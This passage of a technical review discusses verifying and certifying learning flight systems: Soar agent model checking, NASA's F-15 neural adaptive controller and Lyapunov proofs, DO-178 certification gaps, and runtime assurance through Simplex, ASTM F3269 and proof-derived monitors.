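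Another proved property is that the agent can never judge exactly one of the three position sensors to be reliable, because it defines a sensor as reliable if it agrees with at least one of the others. Two sensors with the same error would therefore both count as reliable. Rushby's proof about paired controllers has a similar problem and relies on the assumption that two faulty units never agree.

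The second stage checks whether the agent satisfies its own contract. The team wrote a new translator from Soar to nuXmv, a model checker that handles both real numbers and finite lists of values. The translated agent alternates between a state in which it evaluates its rules' conditions and one in which it applies the selected rule. The translator can only mark a rule as having priority or not, which would not be enough to represent a ranking of three or more timers.

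The team ran 24 queries for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. They also had to model how the aircraft responds to its controls, because without this model nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle.

The work as a whole uncovered nine errors: five in the agent's design, two in the requirements and two in the translation. In one design error, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, which let the throttle exceed its maximum of 1.0. In another, the agent could recommend a replacement sensor without checking that the replacement was reliable. The team found this error only when they compared the contract with the nuXmv properties. Some of the contract's requirements had no exact equivalent in nuXmv, so for those the team proved the closest property they could write.

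The translation errors are more worrying for anyone who wants a program to approve rules. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds an integer, a real number or a word, so the translator has to infer this. It wrongly treated some real numbers as integers. The team report that with an incorrect declaration, every property that should have failed passed instead. They noticed because some proofs succeeded immediately. An automatic approval system might have accepted the rules. One defence would be to include in every run a property known to be false, and discard the results if it passes.

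This version of the agent did not learn. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis reports that the team later added a function that learns how early a pilot wants to be warned about a potentially unreliable sensor. The team then proved that the resulting system meets each of the agent's requirements. If the proof covers every warning threshold a pilot could choose, the agent can keep learning without another check. If it covers only the threshold the agent had learned, someone must repeat the proof whenever the pilot's preference changes.

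### Learning which alerts a pilot wants

A later version learns separate preferences for GPS, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and an inertial unit (which tracks the aircraft's movement). *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) divides the size of a sensor's error into four ranges. The agent never warns the pilot in the normal range and always warns in the most serious one, called the safety range. Learning affects its warnings only in the two ranges in between.

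The agent uses reinforcement learning, so it adjusts numerical scores for existing choices instead of writing new rules. In each trial, the experimenters introduced a random sensor error and the agent decided whether to warn. A scripted pilot gave it +1 if the decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. The display shows what the agent has learned, with errors that trigger an alert in red and the others in green.

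The formal model includes the messages between pilot and agent but leaves out the learning algorithm. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the learned behaviour in simulation instead. They could probably have checked all of it, because three sensors with two adjustable levels each give only six yes-or-no choices, or 64 possible combinations. An engineer could verify all 64 before the aircraft enters service, so one safety argument could cover every outcome of this kind of restricted learning.

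Such a check would also need a definition of an acceptable preference. One of the pilot preferences in the study is to receive GPS warnings at level 1 but not at level 2, where the error is larger. A developer might require any sensor that triggers a warning for a small error to trigger one for a larger error too. The GPS preference would then fail the check, and each sensor would have three permitted settings instead of four, leaving 27 combinations.

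The agent's learned score for warning about small errors in the inertial unit also conflicts with both published accounts of the intended preferences. The score is 0.95, which Ganeriwala and colleagues interpret as confidence that it should warn. But the table of preferences has no warnings for the unit at either level, and in the description of the trials, the scripted pilot expects warnings only from level 2 upwards. An automatic comparison of the learned scores with the intended preferences would have flagged the conflict.

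When Ganeriwala and colleagues changed the formal model so that the pilot could ignore a warning, the tool found a violation in two steps. The aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor even though a reliable one was available and the pilot had never rejected the switch. The agent in the simulator can change sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds, but this appears to apply only in the safety range, and the errors in the counterexample are at levels 1 and 2, where the agent learns.

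More recent work has moved towards a common method for different agent architectures. In their 2026 study of toy models, Ganeriwala and colleagues did not model-check the translations. They plan to build a compiler to do the translation, and to add chunking, reinforcement learning and time limits later. A lost-link drone would need at least chunking and time limits.

### Pyrgies's claim about DO-178C

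None of these studies reports that an aviation authority assessed a learned rule. Pyrgies's 2020 paper, *Towards DO-178C Certification of Adaptive Learning UAV Agents*, proposed a more direct attempt at certification. It claims that a learning drone agent built on a cognitive architecture, the family of systems that includes Soar, could meet DO-178C without changes to the standard. The developer would use the DO-178C supplements on model-based development and formal methods, and DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification. The planned test case was a drone that neutralises rogue drones near civil airports, with field trials.

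The formal methods supplement could help meet some of the objectives that learning undermines. Tool qualification also addresses a real weakness, since the Collins translator's mistakes could have let an unsafe rule through. But a qualified translator and model checker would still have passed the lost-link drone without checking its one-minute limit.

Pyrgies's paper is a research plan for a dissertation due by the end of 2022, so it contains no certification result. The later papers on Soar agents, the 2025 copilot paper and the 2026 paper on toy models, do not build on it or cite it. Both describe the assurance of learning agents as unfinished.

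## Judging learned numbers mathematically in the F-15's neural flight control

Someone had to recheck the lost-link drone's agent whenever it learned a rule. That would be impractical for a controller that changes its own numbers 80 times a second, like the one on a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in 2006. For such a controller, engineers try to prove properties of the formula that changes the numbers, so that they never have to check the numbers themselves.

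### What the network adjusted

NASA wanted a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable without information about the damage. The first generation of its Intelligent Flight Control System adapted indirectly. According to SpaceNews, its software estimated the aircraft's stability and control characteristics in flight, compared them with those stored in a pre-trained neural network, and learned the differences. The second generation adapted directly to errors in the aircraft's response, without those estimates. It needed no information about the failure or the positions of the control surfaces, according to Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues.

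*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the second-generation design. A reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick, and a conventional controller moves the control surfaces to match that response. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add corrections to the controller's commands. Each network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. The networks have 23 weights in all, and some link the axes, so a roll command can produce a correction in pitch.

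Learning changes only the weights. If the aircraft's response differs from the reference model's, the software adjusts the relevant weights until the error is small again. The designers limited the size of each weight and added dead zones, ranges of small errors that the software ignores.

### What NASA flew and found

NASA's main simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings up to 3 are satisfactory, and 7 or more means the aircraft is controllable but poor. The table shows their ratings for holding a precise position. Without a failure, both pilots gave a 2.

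| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

NASA had challenged the team to improve handling by one full level, such as from acceptable to satisfactory. Pilot A's ratings for the first failure improved by that much, from 5 to 3, before anyone turned the learning on. The improvement came from the pilot learning to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without noticing.

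The network did help in some cases. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from normal, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish, and the unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues also report a harder task, in which pilots tracked a target through a 3g turn. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, Pilot A's rating for bringing the gunsight onto the target improved from 5 to 3. But with it frozen 2 degrees from normal, Pilot B's rating for the same task in pitch worsened from 2 to 5.

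The two 7s in the table came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections keep overshooting and make the motion worse. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes investigated one case by copying the weights from the flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into pitch. Setting it to zero restored the normal roll response but brought back some of the unwanted pitching. Changing a different weight from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

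The software did not make that change because the roll errors were too small to leave the dead zone, even while the pilot was fighting the oscillation. This part of the network therefore stopped learning. Every weight was also within its permitted range, so a checker that tested each weight separately would have found nothing wrong.

### A proof about one unknown number

The usual way to analyse a learning formula is Lyapunov's method, which dates from the 19th century. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe it as an energy analysis in which a system is stable if its total energy never increases. The "energy" can be any suitable quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be. A much simpler controller than the F-15's, with one unknown number, is enough to show how the proof works.

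Suppose damage has made an aircraft unstable in pitch, so that any pitching motion feeds itself. Let *q* be the pitch rate in degrees per second, *u* the effect of the controls, and *a* an unknown number that describes the damage. A prime marks a rate of change, so *q*′ is how fast *q* is changing:

*q*′ = *aq* + *u*

The pilot commands a pitch rate *r*, and the reference model produces the desired pitch rate *m*:

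*m*′ = −2*m* + 2*r*

The controller does not know *a*, so it uses an estimate *k*:

*u* = −*kq* − 2*q* + 2*r*

If *k* equalled *a*, the damage would cancel out and the aircraft would follow the reference model exactly. Otherwise there is a tracking error, *e* = *q* − *m*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*e*′ = −2*e* − (*k* − *a*)*q*

The controller learns by changing *k* according to the formula

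*k*′ = *geq*

where *g* sets the speed of learning. The energy-like quantity combines the tracking error with the error in the estimate:

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *a*)²/(2*g*)

*V* is never negative, and it is zero only when both errors are zero. Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *ee*′ + (*k* − *a*)*k*′/*g* = −2*e*² − (*k* − *a*)*qe* + (*k* − *a*)*eq* = −2*e*²

The designer chose the learning formula so that the last two terms cancel. That leaves −2*e*², which is never positive, so *V* cannot grow. The unknown *a* appears in the proof, but the controller never needs its value.

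Suppose *a* is 3, *k* starts at 1, *g* is 4 and there is no tracking error yet. Without learning, the pitch rate would keep rising for as long as the pilot held the stick back. Learning keeps *V* from rising above its starting value of (1 − 3)²/8 = 0.5. Since *e*²/2 is part of *V*, the tracking error can never exceed 1 degree per second.

The error can still grow for a while as *V* falls. If *q* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and *k* has reached 2, *e* grows by 4 degrees per second each second. But *k* rises by 10 per second towards its correct value, and *V* falls by 0.5 per second.

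The proof also limits how long large errors can last. An error of 0.5 or more reduces *V* by at least 0.5 per second, and *V* started at 0.5, so such errors can last for at most one second in total. The proof does not establish when they will occur. If the pilot flies level for an hour, *q* is zero and *k* does not change, so the controller learns nothing until the next manoeuvre. This fits Jacklin's (2008) finding, in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, that Lyapunov proofs cannot guarantee how quickly a controller learns.

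### When no value is exactly right

Real damage rarely changes an aircraft in such a tidy way, and a network with a few weights can only approximate the effect. Let *w* be the part that no value of *k* can cancel, and suppose that it never exceeds 0.4 in either direction. The pitch equation becomes *q*′ = *aq* + *u* + *w*, and the energy calculation becomes

*V*′ = −2*e*² + *ew*

*V* can now grow. If *e* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.4, *V* rises at 0.02 per second. The controller is learning from an error that it cannot remove, and *k* may drift away from a good value while the tracking error still looks small.

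When the error is larger than 0.2, however, the first term outweighs the second and *V* must fall. The designer can therefore add a dead zone that stops learning whenever the error is 0.2 or less. Small errors then cannot make *k* drift, and the tracking error eventually settles to 0.2 or below. Along the way it can reach at most 1.02, slightly more than before. The proof now shows only that the error stays within a bound, not that it disappears.

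The F-15 had dead zones for a similar reason, and its learning formula also included a damping term that pulled the weights back towards zero. But NASA's engineers set the dead zones from simulated flights, at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive manoeuvres. They had no equivalent of the 0.4, because nobody knows in advance how badly a network will approximate an arbitrary kind of damage. Jacklin and colleagues therefore say that the theory shows the errors are bounded, but not how large the bound is or how long they take to reach it.

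A bound on tracking error may also be the wrong thing to prove. During Pilot B's oscillation, the roll error stayed small enough for the learning software to ignore, yet the aircraft was hard to fly. The proof treats stick movements as commands from outside the system and leaves out how the aircraft's response affects the pilot's next command.

### One proof for every later value

The proof does not depend on *a* being 3. It works for any value of *a* from −1 to 3, since *k* starts within 2 of all of them. It also covers every value that *k* takes as it changes, so nobody needs to check each new value as long as the assumptions hold.

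Engineers cannot test every combination of weights that the F-15's neural network might learn. If they tried only five values for each of its 23 weights, there would be about 12 million billion combinations. Simulating them all for just one flight condition would take nearly 400 years at a million simulations a second.

When the drone learned R2, the system S in Rushby's theorem changed and the proof had to be redone. In the F-15, S already contains the learning formula, so a new value of *k* does not change S. If an authority accepted the proof and its assumptions, the approved design could include all the learned values, and the aircraft would not need recertification each time it learned. An engineer who changed the learning speed or the size of a dead zone would still have to redo the proof.

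In the F-15 project, too, the weights could change throughout a flight, but changes to fixed software were expensive. Bomben and colleagues considered running a model of the aircraft's structural loads on board as a safety monitor. The model needed too much memory, and the engineers later had to adjust its limits after comparing it with flight data. Had it been on board, each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight software.

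Programs can help find these proofs. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, verified a learning controller of the same general type by writing templates for the assumptions and guarantees and having a program search for numbers to fill them. The numbers had to make the guarantees hold in every case the assumptions allowed. For the pitch example, a template might be "*V* is some multiple of *e*² plus some multiple of (*k* − *a*)²".

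### Which assumptions can fail in flight

| Assumption in the pitch example | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The damage stays the same while the controller learns | A loose panel flaps, or a second part breaks |
| The controls have their normal effect | A frozen stabilator halves the effect and adds roll |
| The control surfaces can deliver whatever *u* the formula requires | A surface reaches its limit of travel or speed |
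| Commands take effect immediately | Computers and actuators add delay |
| The airframe is rigid | The structure bends and vibrates |
| The sensors measure *q* exactly | Noise looks like a tracking error |
| *w* never exceeds 0.4 | The damage is worse than the engineers expected |

No value of *k* can stop the pitch rate from rising if the damage adds more than the control surfaces can counter. Suppose the surfaces can produce a *u* of at most 12 in either direction. At a pitch rate of 5, the damage adds 3 × 5 = 15, so even with full opposite control the pitch rate rises by 3 degrees per second every second. On the F-15, the larger simulated failures left the working surfaces closer to their limits, and large manoeuvres were more likely to reach them.

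Delay is a less obvious problem, and fast learning makes it much worse. Raising *g* from 4 to 100 lowers the proven limit on the error from 1 degree per second to 0.2. The table below shows how much delay the example controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable, for small disturbances while the pilot holds a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second.

| Controller | Largest error in the proof (degrees per second) | Delay it can tolerate |
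|---|---|---|
| *k* fixed at the correct value | 0 | 232 milliseconds |
| Slow learning (*g* = 4) | 1 | 19 milliseconds |
| Fast learning (*g* = 100) | 0.2 | 0.8 milliseconds |

The F-15's network updated its weights every 12.5 milliseconds. A controller as sensitive as the one in the bottom row could not have tolerated a delay of even one update, although its proof gives the better bound. These figures do not apply directly to the F-15, which had a different and more complicated design, but Jacklin reports the same general effect, with fast learning often causing rapid oscillations, especially when the sensors are noisy. Engineers usually have to find a workable learning speed by trial and error in simulation.

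Hovakimyan, who helped develop L1 adaptive control, reports that Boeing had asked how fast a controller could adapt and still be robust. L1 control is designed to separate the speed of adaptation from robustness, so that a controller can learn quickly and still have a guaranteed tolerance for delay. If the guarantee holds on a real aircraft, L1 control removes one of the worst conflicts in the table. It does not give a control surface more travel or make damage easier to predict.

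The airframe's flexibility also caused trouble for the F-15 team. Their original controller reacted very strongly to errors and coped well with simulated failures, so the neural network had little to contribute. But the controller risked exciting vibrations in the airframe, so the team had to weaken its reactions, and the network then had to contribute much more. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the amount of tuning they needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

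### Tools that judge a network while it learns

Because the assumptions might fail, NASA also built tools to assess the network in flight. The main one, the Confidence Tool, estimates how far to trust the network's output at each moment. Many different sets of weights could fit the data the network has learned from so far, and the more their outputs would vary, the lower the confidence.

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann express this as a band around the output that should contain the correct value with 95 per cent probability, provided the errors follow a normal distribution. They ran three simulations of the F-15. With no failure, the band widened a little after a pilot command and then narrowed as the network adapted. When a control surface jammed, the output had to be much larger and the band was much wider. In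 the third run, with the surface jammed at a different angle, the aircraft was nearly unstable, and the output oscillated widely inside a very wide band.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wings. The band widened sharply after the failure, then narrowed over the next few pilot commands as the network learned. The tool has also run on the F-15's own system. Jacklin (2006) reports in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that high confidence coincided with small control errors for a 2-degree stabilator failure.

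These results suggest that the tool can detect when a network is still learning, which would help in deciding when to stop or restart the learning. They are weaker evidence that it can detect when a network has learned the wrong thing. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish the best set of weights from one that is merely better than its close neighbours. A network can settle on a set of the second kind and stop changing, and the tool may then report high confidence. Pilot B's oscillation looks like a similarly difficult case, because the roll weights had almost stopped changing while the aircraft was behaving badly.

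According to Tech Briefs, an earlier confidence measure for estimates that a learning network could use also accounted for how strongly the aircraft was responding. This is sensible because steady flight provides little to learn from. In the pitch example, *k* can stay wrong for an hour because *q* is zero.

Another approach is to measure the stability of the whole aircraft. For the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, NASA developed software that moved the elevator and rudder slightly, measured the response and calculated how close the aircraft was to instability. The results agreed well with simulation. Jacklin suggests extending this method to learning controllers, which would help because it tests how the weights affect the aircraft. However, a measurement can be out of date as soon as the weights change.

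Before flight, engineers can use a NASA tool called RASCLE to look for failures in simulation. It works out which change in conditions or learning parameters reduces stability fastest and searches in that direction, so it needs far fewer runs than trying every combination. However, it cannot show that it has found every failure.

The F-15's safety did not depend on these tools. A separate limiter cut off the network if its commands moved too far or too fast for too long, and the pilots could also switch back to the ordinary controller.

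### The X-15 and the certification gaps

Adaptive flight control had a bad reputation long before NASA tried neural networks. In November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up on its way back from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its controller adjusted its own gains, raising them until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and then lowering them. The aircraft had drifted off its heading and entered a spin. Adams recovered, but the controller then began to oscillate violently, moving the control surfaces as fast as they could go, and failed to reduce its gain as the air grew denser.

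In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby lists this accident first among the difficulties of certifying such controllers and attributes the crash to adaptive control. That explanation is a little too simple, because the aircraft was already in serious trouble when the oscillation began. But the accident is a fair warning about relying on a controller's stability once the control surfaces have reached their limits.

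Four decades later, Jacklin found that the FAA had still not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, apart from those that look up their gains in a table. He went through 25 kinds of evidence in DO-178B and judged that six were harder to provide for adaptive systems:

- performance requirements
- software requirements, including those derived during design
- the verification plan
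- test cases and procedures
- the certification plan
- records from the software's development

The problem stems from the requirements. Engineers can require an ordinary controller to keep a certain margin from instability, but the usual margins are meaningless for a controller whose gains keep changing. Without an agreed replacement, nobody can write a clear test of whether such a controller is good enough. Jacklin did not count traceability as a special difficulty, although Wilkinson and colleagues later did.

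Some developers argued that they could already produce everything DO-178B required. Jacklin accepted that they could write the documents, but pointed out that the standard has no measure of whether the contents are adequate. The FAA and its representatives have to judge that, and they had no earlier approval to compare with, which made it harder to approve a first system.

Lyapunov proofs alone do not solve this problem. Jacklin doubted that officials would give much credit to a proof that only control specialists could follow, and thought the method might never provide enough assurance for certification. A proof checker could ease the first concern, but it could not show whether the proof's assumptions cover the damage an aircraft might suffer.

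Redundancy checks may also be unreliable for learning controllers. Critical systems often run two different programs and compare their outputs, but two learning controllers could disagree before reaching the same result. The comparison would then raise a false alarm.

Jacklin thought engineers could either require less of the controller, so that they could specify and test it properly, or monitor its performance in flight. Rushby makes a strong case for the first option in his slides. He thinks it is almost impossible to describe in advance the damage a controller must handle, because a piece of wing might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. An authority could therefore certify the controller only for an undamaged aircraft, even though engineers built it mainly to handle damage.

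Rushby considers learning more promising for routine improvements, such as trimming an aircraft more efficiently or replacing some of the separate gain settings, often as many as 30, that engineers must now certify for different flight conditions. The assumptions are much easier to defend because the aircraft is intact, and a simple certified controller could take over if the learning went wrong. The benefit is also smaller, since the aircraft would fly safely without the learning.

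### What has changed since

Researchers have continued to fly learning controllers. NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, has an adaptive component that adjusts the overall gain of a conventional controller in extreme conditions. NASA tested it on an F/A-18 fighter. This is a much narrower form of learning than the F-15's because it adjusts a single multiplier instead of 23 weights. A NASA rocket also does not need a civil type certificate. In Europe, researchers have flown a controller that uses reinforcement learning during flight on an aircraft in the same regulatory class as airliners. They believe it was the first flight of its kind.

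Certification has moved more slowly. Nguyen's January 2018 paper, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still listed certification gaps as a separate topic, ten years after Jacklin's paper. The coming industry standard leaves out learning in flight, so it will not settle what a developer has to prove about a learning formula.

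## Limiting what a learned component can do with monitors and fallback controllers

The F-15's safety depended on a limiter that could cut off the neural network, not on a check of what the network had learned. Some engineers would base the whole safety argument for a learning system on this approach, usually called runtime assurance. They would leave the learned rule or number unchecked and guard against its effects with a monitor and a fallback controller simple enough to verify by ordinary methods.

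### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, comes from industrial control. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to let operators upgrade software while a plant was running, even if the new modules contained errors.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the layer reads through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program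 does, and would be even if a person sorted by hand in its place, so a developer can replace the fast program without redoing the proof.

A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. The system rejects any command that might make it unstable and accepts all others, good or bad. This takes three parts:

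- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified
- a baseline controller, which is simpler and verified
- a decision module, which watches the system and chooses which controller is in charge

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller could stabilise. Neither controller learned, but the same arrangement would work with one that did. The developer would have to show that the unverified software cannot corrupt the other parts, that the secondary controller always runs on time, and that it still works under the faults the engineers planned for.

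### How early the monitor must act

Suppose the survey drone can hover and is flying at 10 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace. The monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback brakes at 2 m/s². If the monitor switched to the fallback only once the drone reached the edge, the drone would travel at least 25 metres past it before stopping.

Braking from speed *v* at a deceleration *B* takes *v*²/(2*B*), which is 10²/4 = 25 metres here. The drone can also travel 10 × 0.1 = 1 metre between checks. The monitor must therefore hand control to the fallback 26 metres before the edge.

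| Situation | Travel between checks | Braking distance | Switching margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, a check every 0.1 s, braking at 2 m/s² | 1 m | 25 m | 26 m |
| The same, but a check every second | 10 m | 25 m | 35 m |
| The same as the first row, but braking at 1 m/s² | 1 m | 50 m | 51 m |
| The same as the first row, but at 20 m/s | 2 m | 100 m | 102 m |

These figures assume that the drone keeps a steady speed until it brakes. If the learned component could accelerate the drone at 2 m/s² between checks, the first margin would rise to about 27 metres. A real design would also have to allow for wind, motor response time, and errors in the measured position.

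The calculation uses only one fact about the learned component, the maximum speed at which it can fly the drone, so the result is the same whether R2, a neural network or a software bug is steering the drone towards the edge.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM International turned this approach into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers any "complex function" that has not been through accepted design assurance, including machine learning and off-the-shelf software. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind, but it may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

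The standard adds to the three parts of Simplex an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses it, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees or comparing independent measurements. The standard also defines predefined bounds, which are the limits of safe operation, and a trigger threshold inside them. The monitor switches to a recovery function, ASTM's term for a fallback, at the threshold. Crossing the bounds means the protection has failed. For the drone, the bound is the edge of the airspace and the threshold is 26 metres before it.

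Designers must also work out where the protection applies. A monitor that relies on GPS works only where there is a GPS signal, and braking to a hover might work only in winds below 12 m/s. The drone is protected only where both conditions hold, and ASTM requires the designer to keep it from operating anywhere else. Other requirements cover the delay between a sensor reading and the completed recovery, jolts when control switches from one controller to another, and failures of the protective parts.

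Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who contributed to the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the protective parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The drone's link-loss software is Level B, so its monitor, switch, input manager and fallback would all have to meet Level B, but the learning component would not. The expensive work is still needed, but it is done on software that does not change.

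One of the standard's examples, from FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. It is backed up by a recovery function, and the pilot can disconnect both. Another example is a system that the US Air Force already uses on F-16s to prevent crashes into the ground. If impact is imminent, it takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The "complex function" here is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The F-16 system is good evidence that the architecture can work in service, but it does not set a precedent for approving software that learns.

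### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how a team at Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 edition to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer. The system has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping more often than necessary, since an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard.

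Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means, and a fourth judges the network's input.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | Preferred when available |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
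| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | Helps decide when to resume after slowing or stopping |

The inertial monitor is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the sideways acceleration would put the estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The monitor therefore starts from the best recent estimate from GPS or vision.

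One program selects the most trustworthy monitor, and another uses that monitor's estimate to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The slow setting is a useful addition to the usual choice between continuing and stopping, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to become more certain. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

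To test the protection, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and taxied the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when the light was different, while another was trained only on afternoon images and taxied it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests are more informative than tests with a good network, which might never have triggered the monitors. But they cover only one kind of defect, and Cofer's slides do not give rates for missed dangers or unnecessary stops.

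The team then moved on to systems that avoid other aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites their 2022 flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

### Monitors derived from a proof

Engineers worked out the margins above by hand and could have left out a term. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, derive the monitor from a proof instead. They start with a model that contains equations for a vehicle's motion and a control program that limits which commands the vehicle may receive. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a vehicle matching the model can never become unsafe.

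For the drone approaching the edge, the proof would rest on a condition that must hold at every moment:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*)

Here *d* is the distance to the edge. If the condition holds, the drone still has room to stop. The proof has to show that the condition is true at the start and that no permitted command can make it false.

A tool called ModelPlex then produces two monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before the drone carries it out. It would let the drone keep its speed for another 0.1 seconds only if *d* is at least *v*²/(2*B*) + 0.1*v*, which gives the same 26 metres. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the drone moved as the equations predicted. If one second of full braking from 10 m/s leaves the drone at 9 m/s instead of 8, the model is wrong and its safety proof no longer applies to this drone.

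Within these limits, the vehicle can use any form of reinforcement learning to find which of the commands proved safe work best.

### Updating the model and its proof together

A single model is rarely right for every flight. Fulton and Platzer therefore introduce "verification-preserving model updates", which turn a model and its proof into a new model with a new proof. KeYmaera X makes this possible by storing a proof as a script that a program can edit.

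Their simplest update fills in a number that engineers did not know when they wrote the proof. Suppose the maker fits a heavier camera to the drone:

1. The existing model and proof use the letter *B* for the braking deceleration, and the proof holds for any positive value.
2. Test flights with the new camera give a value of 1.6 m/s².
3. A program replaces *B* with 1.6 in the equations, in the limits on commands and in the proof script. The condition becomes *d* ≥ *v*²/3.2.
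4. The theorem prover runs the edited script and confirms that the new model is safe.
5. ModelPlex derives new monitors. At 10 m/s, the switching margin is now 31.25 + 1 = 32.25 metres.

Nobody has to write a new proof. But the proof does not show that 1.6 is correct, which still depends on the test flights.

Other updates make larger changes. One adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the safety limits to match. Another replaces a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle. For some simple systems, an update can construct the equations, the controller and the proof from recorded data.

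These calculations take time, so Fulton and Platzer recommend doing them before the system enters service. The vehicle then carries a list of models and identifies which one fits during operation. For example, the drone might have three models, each for a different load.

| Braking in the model | Switching margin at 10 m/s | Predicted speed after braking for one second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 26 m | 8 m/s |
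| 1.6 m/s² | 32.25 m | 8.4 m/s |
| 1.25 m/s² | 41 m | 8.75 m/s |

At first, the drone accepts only commands that are safe under all three models, so it must start braking 41 metres from the edge. If it then brakes for a second and slows to 8 m/s, it discards the lower two models and can use the 26-metre margin. A more active version of the algorithm chooses safe commands that help rule out models.

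Fulton and Platzer prove that this process never leads to an unsafe state if one of the models on the list is accurate, which is a demanding condition. If the drone could brake at only 1 m/s², it would need 51 metres to stop and would overshoot the edge by 10 metres. The braking would also contradict all three models and leave the list empty. The published algorithm allows a command if every remaining model permits it, so an empty list would allow every command. The theorem assumes this case never occurs, but a developer would have to handle it, perhaps by making the drone land immediately.

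The main experiment simulated one car following another, with an unknown factor that changed how strongly the following car responded to commands. The factor stayed the same within each of 1,000 training runs but could change between them. The new method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer, which used a single model. It also scored better on the driving task. In a second experiment, a car drove through an intersection and then past a pedestrian, and the full list of models was restored between the two tasks.

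The results agree with the theorem, but the researchers designed the simulations to meet its main condition, that the list always include the true model. The researchers also translated the monitors into the simulation's programming language by hand, a step that the proof does not cover. Later research on the problem includes *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which cites this work.

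### Why this could spare recertification

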